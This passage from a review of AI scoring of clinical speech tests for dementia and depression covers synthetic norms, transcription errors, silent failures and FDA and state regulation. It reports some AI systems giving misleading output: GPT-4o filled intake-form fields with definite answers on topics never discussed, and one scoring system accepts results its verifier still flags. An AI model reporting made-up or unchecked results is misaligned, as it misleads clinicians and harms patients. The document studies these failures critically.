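Norms depend on the spread as well as the average. If a clinic treated word count as a score and set its cut-off one standard deviation below the synthetic mean, the cut-off would be about 87 words. Between a quarter and a half of the real healthy speakers, probably about 40%, used fewer words than that. A cut-off set the same way from the real distribution should flag about 16% of them.

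The differences between diagnoses are also unreliable. The detailed prompt gave GPT-4o the expected features of each group, such as "limited detail" in Alzheimer's disease, so the output partly repeats the researchers' assumptions. Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's descriptions had an AUC of 0.57 on real speech, compared with 0.78 for classifiers trained on real speech. Some imitations of healthy people mentioned a man mowing a lawn, who isn't in the picture.

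Newer models don't seem to solve the problem of variety. Qiu and colleagues had 34 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate 106 people naming words that begin with F. They told the models each person's age, education and number of correct answers. The table shows how many different words each set of 106 lists contained.

| Source of the lists | Different words |
|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 |
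| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model | 226 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 158 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |

Mixing lists from different models didn't restore the variety, probably because the models chose many of the same words. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with the leading models of late 2026.

The study doesn't directly test whether a model could predict fluency norms, because the researchers supplied the word count, which is what those norms describe. Some models still produced the wrong number of words. Claude 4.6 Opus was off by an average of 3.9 words, nearly one standard deviation in many norms.

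Synthetic norms are hardest to justify for the groups that most need better norms, because researchers have too few real scores from those groups to check the model's output. They can check it for groups with plenty of real scores, but have little need for it there. Generated answers may still help with testing software or drafting a new picture task, since neither use decides whether a patient is healthy.

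### Could automated scoring be fairer than an examiner?

Human examiners can be biased too. An examiner sees the patient's face, hears their accent and may know where they went to school. Any of these could affect how much encouragement the patient gets, whether a doubtful word counts or how severe a symptom seems. A program that receives only a transcript can't be influenced by the patient's face, and it can apply the same written rule in every clinic. Researchers can also have it score thousands of altered transcripts to look for bias, which would be impractical with human examiners.

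These advantages are strongest for rule-based scores from accurate transcripts. They don't remove bias that arises before scoring, such as when an examiner gives some patients more time or a speech recogniser drops some patients' words. A model's bias could also spread further than one examiner's, because every clinic using the same model configuration would make the same mistake.

No study appears to have shown that automated scoring reduces examiner bias in these tests. A study that tested this would need people from several dialect and education groups, and an assessment of their cognition that doesn't depend on the speech test. Several examiners and the automated system would score the same recordings. The examiners and the model would also each score both the human and the automatic transcripts, to find the source of any bias. The main result would be how much scores differ between groups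 among people of equal ability, and whether the system's scores differ less than the examiners'.

Such a study would have to be much larger than most published so far. Suppose the system wrongly flags 16% of healthy people in one group and 30% in another. With 50 healthy people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 30 percentage points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the true rates are the same. With 200 in each group, it would run from about 6 to 22 points.

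## Errors that produce a plausible score and no warning

A silent failure is an error that produces a plausible score and no warning. The table compares it with other problems, using the example of a patient who names 14 animals in a minute.

| What happens | What the clinic receives |
|---|---|
| The software crashes | An error message and no score |
| The system abstains | "Not scored: part of the recording is missing from the transcript" |
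| Two scorers disagree about "bird" | Scores of 14 and 13 |
| The speech recogniser drops four animals unnoticed | A score of 10 |

A crash, an abstention or a disagreement gives someone a reason to check the result, but an incorrect score of 10 looks like any other low score. A system can also override its own warning. Kang and colleagues' system accepts a result after three rounds even if the verifier still flags a problem.

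### The examiner's words in the patient's transcript

Examiners repeat instructions, answer questions and correct mistakes during a test. In one animal-naming test from *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, one person asks whether snakes count and another says they do, but the transcript doesn't mark who is speaking. A scorer that attributes both sentences to the patient will record a repetition the patient never made.

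*Classifying Dementia in the Presence of Depression* (2023) reports that interviewers corrected some of the more impaired patients aloud, which made those recordings unsuitable for training or testing. If the interviewer supplies the right word and the program credits it to the patient, the score is too high.

The examiner's words may also have influenced a 2026 benchmark. In *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, Himadri Samanta trained simple classifiers on Whisper transcripts of the 166 ADReSSo training recordings. Terms that pointed to Alzheimer's disease included "okay", "tell going" and "going picture", which Samanta interprets as signs of vague or hesitant speech. But the software had first removed common words such as "me" and "in", which turns the instruction "tell me what's going on in the picture" into "tell going picture". That phrase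 contains both word pairs, so the classifiers may have partly learned that examiners prompt people with dementia more often.

*Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2025) reports another sign that a classifier can succeed without assessing what a patient says. Using only age and the number of words spoken by either the interviewer or the patient, the researchers predicted dementia in ADReSS with up to 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The word counts probably contributed most of this improvement, because the dementia and control groups have similar ages.

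### Text that nobody said

*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) tested speech recognisers on older Dutch speakers. It distinguishes mishearings, such as confusing "this guy" with "the sky", from two other kinds of error, in which the recogniser produces text unrelated to the recording or gets stuck in a loop, repeating words it has already written.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) report the best-known evidence on invented text, which dates from 2023. They sent 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia to Whisper's online service twice, looked for passages that changed between runs, and checked these by hand. Whisper had invented text in 187 recordings, which were 1.7% of those from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. For example, it added "Thank you for watching!" after one person's unfinished sentence about Cinderella dancing with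 the prince. The method misses any invention that was the same in both runs, so the true rates may be higher.

The recordings of people with aphasia lasted 15.5 seconds on average. If each stretch of that length had an independent 1.7% chance of containing invented text, about 7% of one-minute recordings would contain some. Longer silences made invented text more likely, which is a concern for fluency tests, where people often stop to think.

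In spring 2023, 312 of Whisper's 374 transcripts of the 187 recordings contained invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues tested the recordings again in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in 12 of them, an improvement too large to be luck. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the same recordings. But the researchers had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the result doesn't show how often the other recognisers invent text on other recordings.

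Later tests suggest that the problem has not disappeared:

- *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on Koenecke and colleagues' recordings but looped on 10 of them. Its developers remove these loops by deleting words shorter than 50 milliseconds.
- *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on sounds that contained no speech. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of them.
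- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found a rate of 86.9% for large-v3 on their own non-speech recordings. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced it to 27.3%.

These rates are for recordings without speech, so they don't predict how often Whisper will invent text during a clinical test. Recognisers with other designs may also invent text. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied two recognisers unrelated to Whisper and found that the link between sound and text depends on a late processing stage. They did not measure how often that link fails in ordinary use. No repeat of the aphasia test with a recogniser released in 2026 appears to be available.

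*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) warns that a low word error rate doesn't rule out invented text. If a recogniser adds two animal names to an otherwise perfect transcript of 100 words, its word error rate is only 2%, but the patient's score rises by two.

### Missing words and the 2026 benchmark

Dropped words are harder to notice than invented ones, because the remaining text can look normal. In *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019) added artificial errors to transcripts and found that deletions harmed dementia detection most. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) examined real errors in the ADReSS test set, where switching from human to automatic transcripts changed the prediction for 8 of the 48 people.

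To measure how much a better recogniser helps, Samanta's benchmark compared two sizes of Whisper, base and small, and kept everything else the same. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Classifier | Whisper base | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 73.5% | 78.5% |

Samanta reports that both gains are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.0007. The calculation treats 25 rounds of testing as independent, but every round reuses the same 166 people. A common correction for this overlap raises the p-values to about 0.37 and 0.16. The larger recogniser may well be better, but this is weak evidence for it. The benchmark also used model size as a stand-in for transcript quality, and both versions are much smaller than large-v3.

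Transcription errors vary with the patient's dialect. In *Reading Between the Lines*, they also increased with the severity of thought disorder (a correlation of 0.24). People with more unusual speech are therefore more likely to get an unreliable score.

### Hesitations and mistakes tidied away

A transcript can also make a patient seem more fluent than they are. *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper tends to leave out "uh" and "um", and sometimes gets a word wrong because it treats the filler before it as part of the word. A model that grades fluency from such a transcript is missing some of the evidence.

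Some datasets are edited before researchers receive them. The organisers of NCMMSC2021, one of the Mandarin collections that Rui and colleagues used, removed the pauses from its recordings, so a system trained on them can't learn what a patient's pauses mean.

A language model that corrects transcription errors can also inflate a score. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a program checks the patient's verbal fluency answers, then a language model reviews the rejected ones and guesses which were transcription errors. The prompt instructs the model not to try to improve the patient's score, but because it reviews only rejected words, its corrections can add points and never remove them. If the speech recogniser turns a wrong answer into a valid animal, the program accepts the word and the model does not review it.

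### Answers to questions that nobody asked

In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and GPT-4o interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. Both then filled in the same form, covering topics such as family history and alcohol use, with GPT-4o working from the transcripts of its own interviews. When a topic had not come up, GPT-4o still gave a definite answer 56.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the clinicians. It left 22% of the fields unclear, versus 50% for the clinicians.

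The comparison involved only six clinicians and ten GPT-4o interviews, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a newer model. But the form's "Unclear/Not Addressed" option did not stop the model from guessing.

In Chen and colleagues' psychosis study, o3-mini had to give each of 24 symptoms a number, and the lowest, 1, meant absent. The answer format had no option for symptoms that the interview didn't cover. An interview that covered none of them would therefore total 24, the same as for a person with no symptoms. This may be one reason the scores for open conversations were too low.

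A model can also misinterpret words that the speaker really said. In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, a person whose screening scores were in the dementia range described a grandmother in the Cookie Theft picture, which doesn't contain one. The system, built on the speech model Kimi-Audio, cited this description as proof that the person could identify the main characters, and classified the person as healthy. Checking that the quoted words appear in the transcript would not catch this mistake.

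### The Syndrom-Kurz-Test

Braun and colleagues' 2025 study shows how one good result can mask several of these failures. It used the Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT), a German dementia test with nine short tasks. Seven can be scored from a recording, and the other two involve moving numbered pieces by hand. Memory tasks are scored by the number of objects the person misses, and attention tasks by the time taken, up to 60 seconds. Each result converts to 0 to 3 points, adjusted for age and estimated intelligence. A total of 0 to 4 counts as unimpaired, 5 to 8 as mild cognitive impairment, and 9 or more as dementia.

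The 158 participants were patients at a memory clinic in Nuremberg. They wore surgical masks, and some had strong regional dialects. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the recordings, and a program with fixed rules calculated the scores. The table shows how these scores and scores from human transcripts correlated with the experts' scores. In the letter task, people say a sequence such as "ABBABA" as fast as they can.

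| Group | All tasks, human transcripts | All tasks, Whisper | Letter task, human transcripts | Letter task, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (158) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Unimpaired (68) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Mild cognitive impairment (44) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Dementia (46) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Unimpaired people read the letters quickly and fluently, and this unusual input made Whisper loop. Its word error rate for them was 105%. For every 100 letters they read, it transcribed about 49 correctly, got about 51 wrong or missed them, and added about 54 that nobody had said. More impaired people often used the full 60 seconds and paused between letters, which made their speech easier to recognise.

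Correlations within a group also tend to be lower when its members have similar scores. This may help explain why the correlation for unimpaired people on the letter task was only 0.58 even with human transcripts. The fall from 0.58 to 0.18 is a better measure of the harm done by automatic transcription.

### How pooling hid the failure

Pooling groups can inflate a correlation, as with the one between Xu and colleagues' grades and MMSE scores. In this invented example, six people complete a timed task.

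| Person | Expert's time (seconds) | System's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired A | 16 | 20 |
| Unimpaired B | 20 | 17 |
| Unimpaired C | 24 | 20 |
| Dementia D | 52 | 57 |
| Dementia E | 56 | 54 |
| Dementia F | 60 | 57 |

The correlation is exactly zero within both the unimpaired group and the dementia group. Across all six people it is 0.98, because the system can tell a time of about 20 seconds from one of about 55. Clinics rarely need software for that, but they do need help with people near the cut-off, and the pooled correlation is weak evidence of how well the system scores them.

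Braun and colleagues' overall correlations also appear to pool the tasks, so they combine times of up to 60 seconds with counts of up to 12 missed objects. That makes the correlations even harder to interpret.

Memory tasks can also hide errors, because the recogniser can get a similar share of words wrong in two recordings but take far fewer points off the lower score. It can miss up to ten correct answers from someone who recalls ten objects, but only two from someone who recalls two.

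### When "no answer found" becomes 60 seconds

If the scoring program found no valid letter or number in the transcript, it counted this as no response and recorded 60 seconds, the worst possible time. Suppose a healthy woman finishes the letter task in 20 seconds, but Whisper's transcript contains no valid letters. If this error changes her result on the task from 0 points to 3, and she has 3 points from the other tasks, her total rises from 3 to 6, which wrongly indicates mild cognitive impairment.

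For a patient who really couldn't do the task, the same default gives the right score even if the recogniser identified none of their words. This makes the system look more accurate than it is for severely impaired people. Braun and colleagues warn about this bias but don't report how often the program used the default.

### What the repairs achieved

Braun and colleagues then changed the scoring of three tasks.

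- For the letter task, they used an older type of recogniser, restricted by a grammar of expected answers. The correlation for unimpaired people rose from 0.18 to 0.91, although the researchers caution that this relies on letter sequences in which the examiner intervened.
- For a task that involves counting symbols, they used the time of the last word, whatever it was. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for people with mild cognitive impairment but stayed at about 0.3 for unimpaired people.
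- For a task that involves recognising objects, the language model Qwen2.5-32B removed objects that the patient had denied seeing, as in "there was no dog". The correlation hardly changed in any group.

Together, the changes raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.87 overall and from 0.51 to 0.68 for unimpaired people. The researchers designed the changes after studying errors in these same recordings, so the gains may be smaller with new patients.

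Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to correct the scores in a follow-up on the same 158 people, *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*. The networks used the original score and Whisper's internal representation of the recording. On the counting task, where long pauses had led Whisper to invent words, the typical error fell from 8.1 to 3.7 seconds. But the output is still a single plausible number, so a clinician can't tell when the recogniser has failed. The larger Whisper model had a higher word error rate on the counting task than the small one (123% against 103%).

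Excluding difficult recordings can make a system look better without improving it. *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (2022), an earlier study of 30 patients, reported higher correlations partly because it left out speakers whose speech the recogniser transcribed very badly. A clinic has to score those patients too, and without a human transcript it may not know which patients' speech was transcribed badly.

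### A model that changes without notice

Koenecke and colleagues attribute Whisper's improvement in late 2023 to an update. A clinic using the online service would have received different transcripts in December than in May without changing anything itself.

Making a speech recogniser more accurate can also cause silent errors if the norms were collected with the older version. Suppose a clinic flags scores below 13, based on norms from a recogniser that missed one animal per person. A patient who names 13 animals scores 12 and is flagged. After an update that recovers the missing word, the same performance scores 13 and passes, because the cutoff is still based on the old, lower counts.

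Running a model locally gives a clinic more control only if the clinic keeps the surrounding software fixed. In Baihan Lin's depression study, changing the software and compression altered about a fifth of decisions.

### Checks that would expose these failures

| Check | What it could expose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the transcript with the speech in the audio | Dropped words, text written during silence | Apparently untested as a warning in clinical speech tests |
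| Use a second recogniser | Invented text, loops, dropped words | Five other companies' systems did not repeat Whisper's inventions |
| Rescore recordings with known scores | Changes after an update, systematic errors | Researchers do this once; no trial of routine use appears to exist |
| Fix and record every version | Unannounced updates | Whisper's results changed between May and December 2023 |
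| Record missing answers as missing | Defaults that look like scores | Models sometimes guess even when they can answer "unclear" |
| Report results by severity | Failures hidden by pooling | Worked in the SKT study |

A speech-detection program can check coverage by measuring how much of the recording contains a voice. If it finds 40 seconds of speech and the words in the transcript account for only 25, someone should listen to the rest. Words that the transcript places in silence are also suspicious. This check would miss loops while the patient is talking, as in the letter task, and it needs accurate word times, which Mirheidari and colleagues found hard to get for isolated words. The program would also have to separate the examiner's voice from the patient's.

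A second recogniser will often disagree with the first for harmless reasons. In Braun and colleagues' recordings from nine German memory clinics, Nvidia's Parakeet had a word error rate about 12 percentage points higher than Whisper large-v3's when people with dementia retold a story. Sending every difference to a clinician would save little time. Comparing the final scores would produce fewer false alarms but would miss errors that both recognisers make, such as leaving out "um".

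Running the same recogniser twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, is cheaper but misses errors that occur in both runs.

To catch missing answers, a separate check should confirm that someone asked the question and the patient answered it. *AnchorSIPS* (2026), a collection of synthetic interviews about psychosis risk, links each rating to the passages that support it. Three trained reviewers checked 15 sets of ratings and usually agreed that the passages supported them. A clinic could require similar links and leave a score blank when no passage supports it, but the study doesn't show how well this would work with real patients.

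A set of recordings with known scores has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If an error affects 1% of recordings, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 recordings. A clinic could use fewer if it deliberately included recordings with long silences, rapid letter sequences and quiet voices.

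## What regulators require before and during clinical use

Whether a maker must test a scoring program before selling it depends mainly on the program's intended use, meaning who will receive the score and for what purpose the maker offers the program. The law can treat the same software for scoring the animal-naming test as four different products. The table shows how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, would probably treat each one.

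| Product | What the maker offers | Probable US position |
|---|---|---|
| Research scorer | Scores for comparing groups in a study, with no effect on anyone's care | Not a device |
| Draft score for a clinician | A count of 12 animals, with a label on every word | A device, unless it meets four conditions for exempt decision support |
| Screening result sent to a patient | "Your result suggests a memory problem" | A device |
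| Wellness app | Word games "to keep your mind active" | Not a device, if it has nothing to do with disease |

A research scorer can become a medical device when its intended use changes, even if its code stays the same. A university team that uses it to study how memory search changes with age does not intend it for diagnosis. If the team tests whether it can detect dementia, the FDA's binding rules on device studies (21 CFR part 812) may apply. Those rules exempt most non-invasive diagnostic tests, as long as no one uses the result for a diagnosis without confirming it by an established method. A team could lose the exemption if it e-mailed participants an unconfirmed result of "probable Alzheimer's disease".

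### Which decision support is exempt

In December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support (software that helps a health professional make decisions about a patient) out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a program has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements of the body.
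2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are binding law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is guidance, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA issued the current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made the January changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

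### Can recorded speech meet the conditions?

A product that analyses the sound of a voice for signs of illness almost certainly can't avoid regulation as a medical device. One of the FDA's examples of a regulated device analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting certain sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. The agency treats the sound as a signal, so the product fails the first condition for exemption, and it fails the second because a sound wave isn't medical information.

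The agency has since applied the same reasoning to mental health. At a public briefing on 11 March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official answered a question about software that analyses voice characteristics in a short recording and makes recommendations to a clinician. The official said the software would probably fail the first two conditions, even if a peer-reviewed study had validated its recommendations.

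Transcripts are harder to classify, and none of the FDA's examples covers them. In the closest examples, the FDA treats a scan as an image and an electrocardiogram waveform as a pattern, but it treats a radiologist's written report on the scan, or a clinician's note that the waveform shows atrial fibrillation, as medical information. By analogy, an examiner's handwritten list of 14 animals looks like medical information, and a program that scores it could meet the first two conditions.

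Most products, though, would use a speech recogniser to produce the list from a recording. A maker could argue that turning speech into text is ordinary dictation, with no medical purpose until the scoring begins. The FDA could reply that the product as a whole processes a signal for a medical purpose. The maker's argument would be weaker still for a product that measures pauses, because those measurements come straight from the sound.

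Text can also fail the second condition if its medical relevance isn't well established. The FDA gives the example of a program that predicts heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the program also uses genetic variants with no established link to its recommendation, the FDA regulates it. The number of animals a person names probably meets the condition because clinicians have long used that score, but a set of numbers from inside a language model probably doesn't.

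### What a clinician must be able to review

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, whom the FDA defines as people with a licence, registration or certification to provide health care. This includes speech-language pathologists and psychologists, but not research assistants without such a credential, even if they give the test every day.

The software should also offer options rather than a single recommendation. However, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. An FDA official confirmed at the March briefing that this policy can cover a single risk score. Such a program is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy.

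In one FDA example about cognitive impairment, a program may draft a treatment plan from a patient's existing diagnosis, other conditions, age, sex and preferences, for a clinician to revise and finalise. If the program also analyses a brain scan, the agency will regulate it.

The fourth condition matters most for language models. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the maker give the clinician:

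- the intended users and patients;
- the information the program needs, and how good that information has to be;
- a plain-language account of the method and the data behind it, so that the clinician can judge whether those data resemble their own patients;
- the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the program is untested or unreliable;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted input.

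An official said in March that a language model can qualify as non-device software if it actually lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendation. An explanation alone may not be enough. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because the clinician can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, which of those influenced the result, or how the training cases were distributed across groups.

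A count of the animals a patient named, with a label on every word, could pass this test if the maker also supplied the validation results. A verdict of "probable Alzheimer's disease" with no explanation would probably fail. An urgent warning of suicide risk would probably fail too, because the FDA assumes that a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the reasons. The agency doesn't require a particular study design to show that clinicians can review a program's output, but it may ask a maker for usability tests.

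### The existing class for cognitive tests

A scoring program that doesn't qualify for the exemption may fit an existing device class. The eCFR's *§ 882.1470 Computerized cognitive assessment aid*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines such an aid as a prescription device that uses a person's scores on cognitive tasks to interpret their current level of functioning. The aid is not permitted to identify whether the person has a diagnosis. This binding rule dates from 2015, and the FDA amended it in December 2019.

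A program that reports "12 animals, 13th percentile" could belong in this class, but one that reports "mild cognitive impairment" wouldn't fit the rule's description, because that is a diagnosis. The FDA's product listing describes one type of aid that compares people aged 55 and over with others their age, helps clinicians decide whom to refer for further testing, and tracks changes over time.

These aids are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Most are exempt from premarket notification, in which a maker shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The exemption doesn't apply if the maker intends the aid for diagnostic assessment of a specific disease and the aid relies on visual cues, auditory cues or use of the hand. Section 882.9 also removes the exemption from products with a new intended use or a fundamentally different technology. A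 language model may therefore need premarket notification even if an older program that adds up scores doesn't.

Even exempt aids have to meet special requirements. The maker must test the software, analyse its hazards and describe it in detail, including any proprietary algorithm. The label must summarise the device's performance tests and warn that the device doesn't identify diagnoses and can't diagnose anyone by itself. Where the information exists, the label must also cover sensitivity, specificity, repeatability, construct validity and how the maker chose the cut-off.

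The words "if available" weaken that last requirement, because a maker that never measured repeatability has nothing to report. The rule also doesn't require separate results by dialect or schooling, although the maker must state which people the aid is for.

### Results for patients, and wellness apps

The exemption for decision support doesn't cover software for patients or their families. Software that tells a patient her speech suggests memory problems therefore performs a device function, even if it explains the result well. The FDA may still choose not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products under other policies.

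The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains that, under the 2016 law, software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle isn't a device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA counts mental acuity as a general wellness function, so a wellness app can offer word games and tell users that they named more animals than last week.

The regulatory position changes if an app tells users that their score is typical of early dementia. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January guidance, lists conditions under which the FDA will not regulate certain measurements. The measurements must not guide medical care or replace an authorised device, and they must not imitate values that clinicians use unless the maker has validated them. An app that scored its word game out of 30, with 26 as normal,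 would produce values much like those of the MoCA.

A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" helps only if it is consistent with the rest of the product, including its advertising. Advertisements that promise to detect Alzheimer's disease early are evidence of a medical purpose.

### Replacing the model after authorisation

A company usually needs a new FDA review before it significantly changes a device. This is awkward for devices that use language models, because developers may release several versions of a model in a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their application. According to Shankaran, the founder of a company that sells AI voice agents, a plan contains the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes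 without another application.

If a company expects to replace its speech recogniser, the plan could require it to rescore 300 recordings with known answers, check the results separately for each dialect, and keep the old recogniser if the average count changes by more than 0.25 animals. The plan couldn't cover turning a program that counts animals into one that diagnoses dementia, because that would change the program's intended use. The plan would also be of little use to a company that rents a model online if the provider can change the model without notice.

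### The November 2025 advisory meeting

No generative AI product for a mental health condition had FDA authorisation when the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025. The agency's summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), puts the total number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,200. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 and still included no generative AI product for mental health, according to Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a page from a company that sells a wellness app.

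The FDA mostly asked the committee about treatment. Its main example was a prescription chatbot that gives therapy at home to adults with major depression. The FDA then asked what would change if people could buy the chatbot without a prescription, if it could also diagnose depression without a clinician, and if it could diagnose and treat several conditions that involve sadness.

Committee members considered each of these steps riskier than the prescription version. They said that diagnosing depression requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric causes, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and that current AI couldn't do this reliably. Before accepting such a product, they would want close agreement with clinicians, proof that it can rule out other conditions, extensive randomised trials, and a way for it to stop or pass the person to a human when it is uncertain. They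 were even more worried about children and adolescents.

An FDA official also described how the agency reviews diagnostic products, including those that analyse conversation. The review depends on the product's role in the diagnosis, its data sources, how its developers built the algorithm, and who uses it. The main risks he named were wrong or misunderstood results, late detection of a crisis, and unsuitable treatment.

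Speakers disagreed about products that change after approval. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine possible drift before a product goes on sale. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, thought makers should test their products continuously and the FDA should audit that testing.

The committee is only advisory, so none of this is binding. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The paper is neither a rule nor guidance, and the FDA is asking for comments on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA would judge a product by how independently it acts and how serious a mistake would be. A draft score that a clinician checks would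 rank lower on independence than a result sent straight to a patient.

The Chamber supports the approach but wants it refined. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with a wide range of advice.

### Kintsugi and the search for an approved speech test

No product that detects dementia or depression from speech appears to have FDA clearance. There also seems to be no public record of the FDA refusing one, but the agency doesn't normally publish the applications it turns down, so it may have refused some.

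The best-documented attempt to get FDA authorisation is by Kintsugi, a Californian company whose software looked for depression and anxiety in about 20 seconds of speech. The software analysed how people spoke and ignored what they said, so it wasn't a language model reading a transcript. Kintsugi wanted to use the FDA's De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

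Chang's slides for the November 2025 meeting, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe four preliminary one-hour meetings with the FDA.

| Year | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The De Novo route and the reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use, pilot results and the design of the main study |
| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, the analysis plan, and how to settle disputed diagnoses |
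| 2025 | Clinical usefulness, precision and tests with users |

In the main study, Kintsugi compared its software with the SCID-5, a structured diagnostic interview that a clinician conducts. The study was prospective and double-blind, a stronger design than most research on speech and dementia uses. But the slides don't give the software's sensitivity or specificity. They mention a lower bound of 75% for both, apparently as a standard for judging the software.

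The slides also give an indeterminate rate of 35%, which is the share of people who got no result. Chang, the company's founder, argued that this would still be a 15-fold improvement, because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include screening for depression or anxiety. That comparison counts every result, right or wrong. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients are depressed, sensitivity and specificity are both 75%, and patients with and without depression are equally likely to get no result. The software would correctly flag about 49 people and wrongly flag about 146. Another 35 depressed people would get no result.

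Kintsugi closed in early 2026 without a decision from the FDA. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission, and that government shutdowns had slowed the process. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, adds in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed its application.

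Chang writes in her closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could give the impression that it received clearance. The case shows how expensive the process can be, but not whether the FDA would have accepted the evidence.

Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. A company that builds on it would still need to submit its own application to regulators. Nicholas Cummins of King's College London told Hart that open releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect.

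The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets some companies sell a product first and collect much of the evidence afterwards. Joining the pilot does not give a product FDA clearance. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* reports that Unpacked, a generative AI product from Limbic, is on the US market through the pilot without FDA authorisation.

### State laws on AI in mental health care

States regulate professional practice, so a professional may not be allowed to use a product even if the FDA has cleared it. Illinois passed one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the service, and it defines therapy to include diagnosing mental health conditions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

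Licensed professionals in Illinois may use AI for administrative work and for some supporting tasks, such as preparing notes, if they take full responsibility for the output. Before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed therapy session, they must tell the patient in writing what the AI is for and obtain consent. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to patients as a therapist would, or detect emotions or mental states.

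The ban on detecting mental states matters most for speech scoring. It could cover a program that rates depression from a therapy session, even if a psychologist reviews every score. It is less likely to cover a program that counts the animals a patient names during a memory clinic test. The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a psychiatrist might lawfully use a tool that a psychologist could not.

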